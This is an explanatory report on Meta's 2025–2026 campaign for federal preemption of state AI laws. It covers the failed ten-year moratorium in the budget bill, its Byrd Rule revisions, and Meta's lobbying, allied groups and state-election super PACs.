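# Meta's push for federal preemption of state AI laws

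## What Meta asked for in March 2025, and the case for and against it

Since March 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops artificial intelligence (AI) models, has asked the US government to override state AI laws. Each state may regulate companies that do business within its borders, but Congress may override those rules because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called federal preemption. Congress has usually used it to replace many state rules with one national rule, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article from June 2025, gives these two precedents.

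AI had no such national rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) found that all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted some, while Congress passed no significant AI legislation. The state laws vary widely, and another law firm, Mintz (2025), singles out three as important. Colorado's requires audits of "high-risk" AI, including systems used in hiring. Tennessee's protects people against AI impersonation of their voices, and Utah's set up a state office to oversee AI. In June 2025, New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act, a bill that would require developers of powerful models to carry out safety tests and risk assessments.

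### The request

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited public comment on an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered in January to sustain American dominance in AI and remove burdensome rules. The government's docket, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses, including Meta's, from a comment period that closed on March 15. Obsolete quotes Meta as asking for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda".

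That is an odd test, because courts ordinarily ask whether a state law conflicts with a federal law, not with an agenda. An agenda binds no state, and an administration can change it whenever it likes. Discussing a later executive order, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that Congress presumably has the power to preempt state AI laws but had passed no AI regulation that could do so. Meta's request therefore needed an act of Congress to have much force, but the sentence Meta wrote describes no such act. It includes neither a moratorium nor federal rules to replace the state ones. Either a narrow statute striking down a handful of laws or the ten-year moratorium that the House passed two months later would have satisfied the request.

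Preemption does not seem to have been Meta's main concern in the filing. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, written from a copy that Meta supplied, says most of the filing argues for "open source" AI. Meta also asked for an executive order declaring that training on copyrighted material is fair use. Platformer's account of the filing does not mention state laws.

Other companies were more specific, or left the subject alone. The table sets out the requests as Obsolete reported them.

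| Company | Asked for preemption? | What would replace state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Not specified |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital firm) | Yes, of state restrictions on model development | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Yes | A "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Google | Yes | A national framework for frontier models, focused on national security |
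| Microsoft | No mention | – |
| Anthropic | No mention | – |

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reports that OpenAI suggested giving companies relief from state rules in return for voluntary government access to their models. That is weak regulation, but it is an offer, and Google's framework was also at least nominally a replacement for state rules. On what to offer in return, Meta was closer to Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic focused instead on asking for federal capacity to test powerful models for cyber and biological weapons risks, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The same roundup shows that companies other than AI developers also wanted preemption, including Uber and JPMorgan Chase. TechNet, a trade association to which Meta belongs, did propose a moratorium.

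### Compliance cost and the patchwork

Meta's most direct argument against state rules, as paraphrased by PYMNTS, was that fragmented rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. The industry calls this problem a "patchwork", meaning state laws that differ in their definitions, scope and duties.

A company that offers the same model nationwide must work out, for every state with an AI law, whether the product falls under that state's definition and what follows if it does. It can then build different versions for different states, which is expensive, or a single version to the strictest standard, which lets one legislature set the rule for everybody. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same complaint in 2025 when he said that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess".

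As a measure of the patchwork of state AI laws, industry groups liked to cite a count of nearly 800 AI bills in the first months of 2025, but IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted that not all of them put requirements on the private sector. Most bills also fail to become law. In August, Mintz counted 260 bills affecting AI across 40 states, of which 22 had been enacted. The two counts clearly use different definitions of an AI bill, and neither measures how many laws a company such as Meta would have to obey, which is certainly far fewer than 800.

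The evidence is poor for a stronger version of the complaint, that the laws conflict. Two laws strictly conflict when a company cannot obey both because one state requires what another forbids. Obsolete found little sign of this and asked supporters of the moratorium for examples. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. But a company facing two definitions can follow both laws by treating a product as covered if it meets either one, though this may be wasteful and may sweep in products that one of the states never meant to regulate. When Obsolete pressed Chilson for mutually exclusive requirements, he gave none.

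The best candidate for a real conflict between state laws involves Colorado and California. Colorado's AI law requires companies to keep hiring data so that they can prove they did not discriminate, while California's privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted. If an applicant asks an employer to delete an application covered by both laws, Colorado's law seems to forbid what California's requires. But California's law exempts data that a company must keep under another legal obligation, so the employer can keep the records Colorado requires and must delete whatever no other law obliges it to keep.

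So the duties don't clash, but somebody still has to go through the file and decide which records fall under which duty. One resolved example and an argument on social media can't prove that no two state AI laws conflict. Still, the people arguing for preemption had every reason to find a contradiction and did not offer one. The cost argument still holds in a weaker form. It supports harmonizing definitions and duties, and perhaps limiting how far one state's law reaches into another, but it much less obviously supports having no state rules. President Trump raised the concern about reach in his December 2025 executive order, complaining that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders (Federal Register, 2025).

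### Competition with China

Meta's second argument was that the United States is in a race with China. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, made the general case in *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored Axios interview. He said that the United States is ahead, but not by much, and that the Chinese government will remove the obstacles its own companies face. If he is right, obstacles at home could cause the United States to lose its lead. His example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable open model had startled the industry at the start of 2025.

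In the March submission, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". If Washington put export controls on them, Meta wrote, companies like DeepSeek would set the standard the world builds on. This is an argument against a federal restriction. It supports preempting state laws only if those laws slow American developers enough to matter, and Meta gives no estimate of that in the quoted passages.

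China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, which complicates the argument that regulation holds developers back. Obsolete points out that Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams in June 2025. Such controls had not stopped Chinese developers from narrowing the gap with American ones, reportedly from years to months. Some regulation may well slow a country's developers, but the Chinese case suggests that the effect is small compared with other factors, such as talent and chips.

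Platformer was suspicious of the argument for another reason. It thought Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. Meta's record supports this. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by Meta's president of global affairs, presented open models as a way to establish the United States in the AI race in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The argument isn't false just because Meta had made it before, and DeepSeek arguably strengthened it. But Meta's submission left out that Chinese military researchers had also built on Llama, Meta's own open model.

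### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta calls its own models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative says Meta's license restrictions disqualify them. Meta (2024) told the federal government that open-weight models give developers a foundation that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. In 2025 it added that restricting these models would leave authoritarian governments to fill the gap.

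The most likely connection between open models and state law is that a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has released them, or see what people do with them. A state law that made developers responsible for later misuse, or required them to keep safeguards working, would be harder for an open developer to comply with than for a company that runs its model on its own servers. This is a real problem with some possible laws, but it has little bearing on Tennessee's rules about voices or on an audit of hiring software, so it supports preempting a few laws at most.

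The argument also depends on Meta releasing its models. It was doing so in March 2025, and the Llama family had been open-weight since February 2023. But Muse Spark, the first model from the company's new Superintelligence Labs, came out closed in April 2026, which The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) called a break from the Llama heritage. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay the same day urging Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. One hurdle he named, access to training data, is largely a question of copyright, which is already federal law.

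On October 12, 2026, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models," and offered them only through its own API and coding product. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would open them, though its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said, "We're still committed to open source." Three days later Meta did publish the weights of another model, with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

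The claim in that title is fair. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model by some distance, but places it behind the best Chinese ones. He thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, released when Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3. Under the license, a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta.

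Meta no longer releases its leading models openly, though it does release good models that are slightly less capable. The open-weight argument still applies to those, and it matters more to the United States now that Meta makes the country's best open models. But a state law aimed only at the most capable models would cover Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps on its own servers. For that model, Meta is in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic.

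### Preempting something with nothing

Even someone who accepted all of Meta's arguments could object that its request didn't include a federal standard to replace the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had co-chaired a House task force on AI that floated preemption together with a strong federal standard in December 2024. At a conference in February 2025, he explained why the two had to go together: "We can't preempt something with nothing". States would want to know that someone else would regulate AI before they gave up doing it themselves.

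Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, developed the objection that June in a New York Times op-ed against the moratorium. He had some sympathy with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because without a plan for federal action the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". According to Obsolete, Congress had never really blocked state laws in any field without putting a national policy in their place.

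Supporters of preemption reply that some rules would remain, because laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. TechFreedom, a think tank, told the White House that it should dispel the "myth" that AI is unregulated and enforce existing laws. Uber said much the same about most AI risks. Altman defended waiting on different grounds, arguing that the technology could overtake any rule that takes years to write.

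The reply works well for some harms, because laws against discrimination still apply to a lender that discriminates by algorithm. It works badly for a duty like the one in the RAISE Act, which is meant to make developers test a model before anything has gone wrong. General laws against fraud or discrimination contain no such duty. Altman's worry about slow rules applies to Congress at least as much as to the states. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind several technology bills, pointed to his state's 2018 privacy law. The industry had warned of a patchwork then too, and asked for a federal law instead. Six years later Congress still had not passed one, and Wiener blamed some of the same companies for blocking it.

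In its request, Meta did not rule out a federal replacement for state AI laws, but it did not ask for preemption to wait for one. Obernolte had said that preemption must wait for a replacement, but within months he was one of the main House supporters of a moratorium that included no federal standard.

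## How the ten-year moratorium was written and voted down

The moratorium that Obernolte supported would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. It was one section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending bill that carried President Trump's domestic agenda. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

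The House passed the moratorium as a flat ban. Senate Republicans then rewrote it, tying it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42.5 billion for extending internet access to underserved areas.

| Version | Length | What a state would lose | Which state laws would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May 22 | 10 years | The power to enforce its AI laws | Criminal laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and rules that treat AI like other systems doing similar work |
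| Senate text, June 5 | 10 years | New BEAD money if it regulated AI, and possibly its existing BEAD money | Much the same, but with no exemption for criminal laws |
| Revised Senate text, late June | 10 years | Nothing but the new money if it turned that down. If it accepted, the power to enforce its AI laws, with its whole BEAD grant at risk | As in the June 5 text |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 29 | 5 years | As in the revised text | Also laws on child safety and on a person's voice or likeness, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

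### A flat ban

The bill containing the moratorium passed the House 215 to 214. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties and limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which excludes very little commercial software. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin expected the ban to override existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, and more than 1,000 pending bills.

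The ban reached well beyond chatbots because it also covered "automated decision systems". The Senate's later wording defined these to include any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. A formula that ranks rental applicants would probably have counted.

The moratorium's effect on general laws, such as those on privacy or consumer protection, was less clear. Supporters of preemption said these laws would still protect people. McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* (2025) notes that the House text spared requirements that apply equally to other systems performing similar functions, but did not define the "substantive" requirements it blocked. California's attorney general had already announced that he would apply the state's existing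 privacy law to AI developers. The state and a company could have disagreed over whether the moratorium forbade this.

### Why the ban needed broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a bill on taxes and spending pass with a simple majority. To keep other policies out of such bills, the Byrd Rule requires each provision to change federal spending or revenue in a way that isn't "merely incidental" to a different purpose. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test, and its supporters then need 60 votes to keep it.

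The Congressional Record (2025) shows how the rule was applied on the night of the moratorium vote. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted to require Congress to approve certain defense-production financing before the money went out. A fellow Republican objected that the requirement did not change spending or revenue, and Kennedy lost with 42 votes. Provisions rarely face such an objection, because the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, reviews the bill first and the majority normally removes whatever she finds out of order.

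The House had paired its ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, argued that this pairing did not satisfy the rule. A provision with no budget effect of its own can stay in a reconciliation bill if it is a necessary condition of one that does, but the Commerce Department can modernize its systems whether or not states regulate AI. In 2021 the same Senate parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum-wage increase in a reconciliation bill, even though it had a much closer connection to the budget.

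Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to put its $500 million into BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, and to make compliance with the moratorium a condition of the funding. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that tying the ban to federal spending improved its chances under the Byrd Rule. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, approved the revised text on June 21. Some prominent Republicans, including Vice President JD Vance, had expected her to reject it.

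Five days later MacDonough reopened her decision because, according to Obsolete, the text might have let the Commerce Department take back existing BEAD money from states that had accepted none of the new money. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the progressive Center for American Progress, goes further and argues that Cruz's first text would have bound every state and mentioned BEAD only in passing. Cruz's committee revised the text so that only states taking new money would put their older grants at risk. Bublé (2025), in *Senate Says AI Is In, Some Spectrum Parts Out Of Budget Bill*, reported that on June 27 MacDonough let the revised version stay.

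### Montana and New York

BEAD had set aside similar sums for Montana and New York, but Obsolete calculated that the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. (BEAD is a one-time grant, so these figures overstate how much either state relies on it in a given year. The gap between them, a factor of about 70, is what matters here.)

The June 5 text may have allowed the Commerce Department to withdraw the whole grant from any state that enforced an AI law. If so, New York could have absorbed the loss and kept its laws, but Montana would have found that very hard. The threat would therefore have been strongest against rural, mostly Republican states, which were less inclined to regulate AI anyway, and weakest against the states whose laws the industry most wanted to stop.

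Under the revised text, both states could refuse the new money and carry on as before. An even split of the $500 million would give each state about $10 million. If Montana accepted its share and later enforced an AI law, it could also lose the much larger grant, so a careful governor had good reason to decline. Obsolete still predicted that poorer states would be more tempted, and warned that some might not understand the risk because the factsheet from Cruz's committee did not mention it. In many states, a governor could accept the money alone, and the decision would bind the next governor.

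On June 30, Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, still disagreed about whether the provision could make all $42.45 billion conditional on compliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell said it could. Cruz was right about states that took no new money. For states that did, Cantwell had the better reading, because the final wording let the department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the conditions, without limiting this to the new funds.

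Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, noted that under the text an accepting state may not "enforce" its AI laws. Courts have read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing companies to sue. An AI developer could therefore have sued to block a state's law, even if the Commerce Department took no action against the state.

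Because of the Byrd Rule, the national ban had become an offer that California and New York could decline. If they had declined, companies would still have had to comply with those states' laws, and the patchwork of state laws the industry complained about would have remained.

### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium because it threatened laws on children's online safety and the ELVIS Act, her state's law on AI voice imitation. Child safety was a real concern because the Senate text, as Alvarez pointed out, lacked the House version's exemption for criminal law. That could have affected laws such as Utah's ban on child sexual abuse material, which the state had extended to AI-generated images.

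On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the pause to five years. Their amendment listed examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could still enforce, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. But it protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

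That condition may have undone the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025) argues that the ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies and a court could easily call the burden disproportionate. One could avoid this result by reading the condition as applying only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law. The paper considers that reading unlikely, partly because a comma precedes the condition and partly because common law is general by nature and hardly needs such a limit.

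Supporters of the moratorium disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the amendment only named some laws that were already exempt. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason (*Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*) that the wording made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive. He may have been right compared with the earlier text, which did not mention them. But a law written because of AI will usually burden AI more than anything else, and the drafters could have exempted the listed laws outright instead of choosing a test that companies could litigate.

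### Who opposed it

State officials objected first, and many of them were Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders that it was "irresponsible" to block all state action while Congress failed to act. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, also lists state legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the governors.

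Child-safety groups and bereaved parents joined the campaign against the moratorium, and the groups played a large part in it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

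These groups still opposed the compromise. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of objections to the deal, Common Sense Media complains that the senators wrote the new language without its input. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued, like Arnold and Bullock, that laws responding to AI burden AI by design. The National Conference of State Legislatures also remained opposed.

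Republican senators had two main reasons to object. Josh Hawley of Missouri disliked giving special treatment to large technology companies. Rand Paul of Kentucky thought the federal government was overreaching and that states should be free to experiment. A better list of exemptions might have satisfied Blackburn, but it would have done little to address Paul's objection.

### The vote

An amendment to remove the moratorium needed a simple majority. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side supported it, four Republican votes would bring the total to 51 and pass it. Three would produce a 50–50 tie, which defeats an amendment. An amendment against private-school scholarships failed 50–50 the same night.

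The opponents seem to have had about four Republican votes, roughly the number they needed, before Blackburn abandoned the deal. News From The States listed three likely Republican votes against the moratorium: Hawley, Kansas's Jerry Moran and Wisconsin's Ron Johnson. Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal. Cruz later told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily", which is doubtful unless the new terms had won back some of these four. Still, Jim Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive.

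Late on June 30, Blackburn withdrew her support. She called the language of her amendment "unacceptable" and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole section. On the Senate floor, Cruz said that Trump had thought the compromise "a terrific agreement". He blamed its failure on "outside interests", among them China and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate remove the moratorium by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted.

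Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and Cruz voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted against removing it.

### What the margin shows

The vote looks like an overwhelming rejection of preemption, and some observers took it that way. Inside Privacy wrote that strong resistance from both parties cast doubt on future attempts to pause state AI laws. Obsolete agreed with one of the idea's originators that the defeat was "a major turning point" in American technology policy.

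The 99 votes against the moratorium are a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz had given up before the vote, so his allies would have gained nothing by defending the moratorium and would have annoyed their governors. Because the compromise had collapsed, senators were also voting on the older ten-year text, which its sponsor had tried to replace. Before the collapse, perhaps four to seven Republicans were publicly opposed or had voiced concerns. That was probably enough to defeat the moratorium, but far fewer than the 52 of 53 Republicans who voted against it.

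Alvarez argues that the moratorium failed because of how it had to be written for reconciliation, and that most senators do not necessarily oppose a ban on state AI laws. This reading is more credible because the Center for American Progress opposes such bans and could have claimed the vote as a mandate. But the Center also had a reason to stress that the danger remained, since Republicans were planning another attempt when the report came out in November 2025.

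Senator Marsha Blackburn's explanation supports Alvarez. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she says Congress can't block the states until it passes "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She was willing to override state laws if federal ones replaced them. Reconciliation made that trade almost impossible, because safety duties for AI companies would have had at most an incidental effect on the budget and so would have been open to challenge under the Byrd Rule.

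The budget bill also had too few votes to spare for a disputed policy, and Republican leaders had little reason to risk their tax cuts for a provision on AI. The House had passed the bill by one vote in May, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, promised to vote against it if it came back with the moratorium. The Senate passed the finished bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie.

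Reconciliation procedure only partly explains the moratorium's wording and defeat. MacDonough had cleared the revised text under the Byrd Rule, which did not require the "undue or disproportionate burden" test. The governors and senators who objected on grounds of states' rights would have objected to an ordinary bill for much the same reason. Reconciliation also gave the moratorium its best chance of passing, since it needed only 50 votes and the vice president. An ordinary bill could include federal standards to replace the state laws, but with 53 Republicans in the Senate, it would need at least seven votes from outside the party.

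## How Meta used lobbyists, allied groups and election money

Meta's trade associations publicly endorsed the moratorium, and an advocacy group that Meta had funded ran ads for it, but Meta itself seems never to have endorsed it in public. Meta's own lobbyists worked on the budget bill without disclosing what they wanted from it. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, Meta began spending heavily on state elections, this time under its own name.

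### Meta's own lobbyists

Meta spent $13.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Minkin (2025), in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the advocacy group Issue One, calls this the company's highest first-half total since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. Meta had 86 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress. (A later filing, summarized by Quiver Quantitative (2025), puts the April–June figure at $5.96 million instead of about $5.8 million, so the true total is probably closer to $14 million.)

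Meta's lobbying spending in the first half of 2025 is weak evidence of a push for the moratorium. It was only 1.5 percent, or about $200,000, higher than in the first half of 2024. According to Axios (2025), it fell from $8 million in the first quarter to $5.8 million in the second, when the House passed the moratorium and the Senate rewrote it. The total also covers every issue Meta lobbied on, including undersea cables, digital services taxes and visas for skilled workers.

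Lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on, but not the position it took. In its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June, Meta named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", but did not use the words "moratorium" or "preemption". contributions.fyi's tally of disclosures, *Meta Platforms, Inc*, counts two reports filed for Meta between January 2025 and September 2026 that name the bill, and neither states a position.

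Meta had other reasons to care about the bill, which contained large tax breaks for companies. But it listed the bill under "computer industry", next to AI and child safety, and reported no contact with Congress under tax. This suggests that its lobbyists were interested in the technology provisions, of which the moratorium was the most prominent. The evidence is weak, because Meta also listed a rule on payment systems under "computer industry" and may have used that heading for anything that didn't fit elsewhere. Anthropic's filing for the same quarter was more specific, covering "AI provisions in the reconciliation bill", according to Axios.

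Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, another record and about 8 percent more than in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Most of the increase came in the second half of the year, after the moratorium had failed. In the first half of 2026 Meta spent about $13 million, slightly less than in the first half of 2025. It spent $7.08 million in the first quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), and nearly $6 million in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

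Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress, so Meta gives through a separate political committee, Meta PAC. The committee gave $663,200 to 148 current members between 2021 and 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi. The typical member received between $2,000 and $7,000, which is too little to explain anyone's vote on the moratorium.

### Trade associations

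Companies largely left the lobbying for the moratorium to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Meta belongs to several associations that supported the moratorium.

TechNet proposed a moratorium on state AI laws before the House wrote one. In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, TechNet (2025) describes itself as a bipartisan network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and the states. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) quotes its request for "a moratorium on state legislation" about the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, "until national standards are adopted".

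TechNet's version was much narrower than the House text, which also covered ordinary scoring software. It would probably have spared Tennessee's law on voice imitation and Colorado's on hiring systems. Unlike the House text, it treated the moratorium as a temporary measure until federal rules were in place. But TechNet set no deadline. If Congress never adopted standards, the moratorium would never end, and companies that preferred no rules would have a reason to keep Congress from adopting any.

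The associations supported the ten-year version as it stood once it was drafted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *250609 Coalition AI Moratorium Senate Lettership Final* (2025), a letter from a coalition of business associations to Senate leaders, says they "strongly support" it. The letter adds that a patchwork of state laws hurts even states that pass no AI laws, because companies want to sell one national product and will limit it to satisfy the states with such laws. NetChoice, another association, told senators that a pause would give the federal government time to develop a national approach.

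Meta is a member of TechNet, the Chamber and NetChoice, but membership is weak evidence of what a company wants. On its page about political engagement, Meta writes that it does not always agree with the groups it works with and that membership is not an endorsement. Companies routinely say this, but here some evidence supports it. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, and its chief executive opposed the moratorium. The groups Meta lists as having worked with in 2025 include both the Abundance Institute, whose head of AI policy was one of the moratorium's loudest defenders, and the National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed it to the end.

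Anthropic publicly disagreed with the associations' position, but Meta does not appear to have distanced itself from it. Meta had made a similar request of its own in March.

### The American Edge Project

The American Edge Project is an advocacy group that can legally keep its donors secret, but Meta is known to have been a major donor. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that Meta gave it $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source Transformer could not identify.

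In 2025 American Edge told Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital ads to support the moratorium, Obsolete reported. Viewers might not have guessed that purpose from the group's ads around that time, in which American manufacturers talked about AI and one warned against letting China gain the advantage.

Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025) describes another seven-figure advertisement, "Values", which the group released two weeks before the House vote. The ad warned that whoever dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence" will define the future, and that China's vision rests on censorship and control. None of the lines Axios quotes mentions the states or their laws. It isn't clear whether "Values" was part of the campaign the group described to Punchbowl.

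American Edge had used a similar approach in 2024. Transformer found more than 150 Facebook ads that the group ran from February to June of that year, costing between $150,000 and $190,000 in total. Many asked people to write to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", without naming the bills. Doug Kelly, American Edge's chief executive, told Transformer that the group was informing people about China's plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader.

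Meta's early money helped build American Edge, and Meta still named it in 2025 as a group it worked with. Whether Meta paid for the 2025 advertisements is unknown. The group's message was close to Meta's, including its emphasis on open models, but that would be true even if Meta had given it nothing since 2020.

### Who drove the moratorium

Reporters consistently describe Meta as a backer of the moratorium, mostly without naming their sources. Bloomberg Government called the moratorium a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist acting for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google was pushing for it. A political consultant advising the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had become the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules, while Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were "pretty tame".

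An unnamed lobbyist gave Obsolete a different account of the provision's origin, calling it a "fluke" that Andreessen Horowitz had pushed for because the firm was inexperienced enough to ask for exactly what it wanted. According to the lobbyist, the large technology companies all wanted blanket deregulation too, but did not ask for it because they worried about looking greedy.

Both accounts could be true if Andreessen Horowitz pushed for the provision first and Meta supported it afterwards. The consultant, however, traced the provision to a coordinated effort by technology companies that were already facing AI bills in several states. According to the consultant, the companies hoped to make legislators elsewhere wonder whether their bills would survive. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, had already proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. The institute's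 funders include Google and Amazon, but it does not publish a full list.

Several people in the industry publicly defended the moratorium or preemption in June 2025. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, begged Republicans on X not to drop the moratorium, and Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist supported preemption on LinkedIn. Fred Humphries of Microsoft told Bloomberg that the country must avoid 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. Unlike Microsoft, Meta had asked for preemption in March, but neither Bloomberg nor Obsolete quotes a Meta executive, and Meta did not answer Obsolete's questions.

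Meta very probably wanted the moratorium and had at least one lobbyist pushing for it. The evidence that Meta invented it is much weaker, since the only two people who describe its origin are anonymous and disagree. Meta's silence may have been tactical. Senator Hawley and child-safety groups were already attacking the provision, so an endorsement from the owner of Instagram could easily have cost votes.

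### State elections after the vote

Without the moratorium, states could keep passing AI laws, so Meta tried to influence who would write them. In August 2025 it launched Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "META", for elections in that state. In September it launched the American Technology Excellence Project for races across the country. Both are super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

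Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* reports that a Republican operative, Brian Baker, and a Democratic consulting firm, Hilltop Public Solutions, would run the national committee. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president listed as a lobbyist in the company's April–June filing, said the committee would back state candidates of either party "who embrace AI development". Meta justified the committee by citing the 1,100 state technology bills introduced that year and competition with China, the same arguments it had made for preemption.

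Electing friendly state legislators can stop a state law from passing, though it can't override one. Blocking a law matters most in a large state such as California, whose rules can become the national standard in practice. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive (2025) that AI policy would no longer be decided in Washington: "Now the sphere of influence is the state house." Axios wrote that Meta might have a harder time in the states than in Congress, where gridlock already stops most bills.

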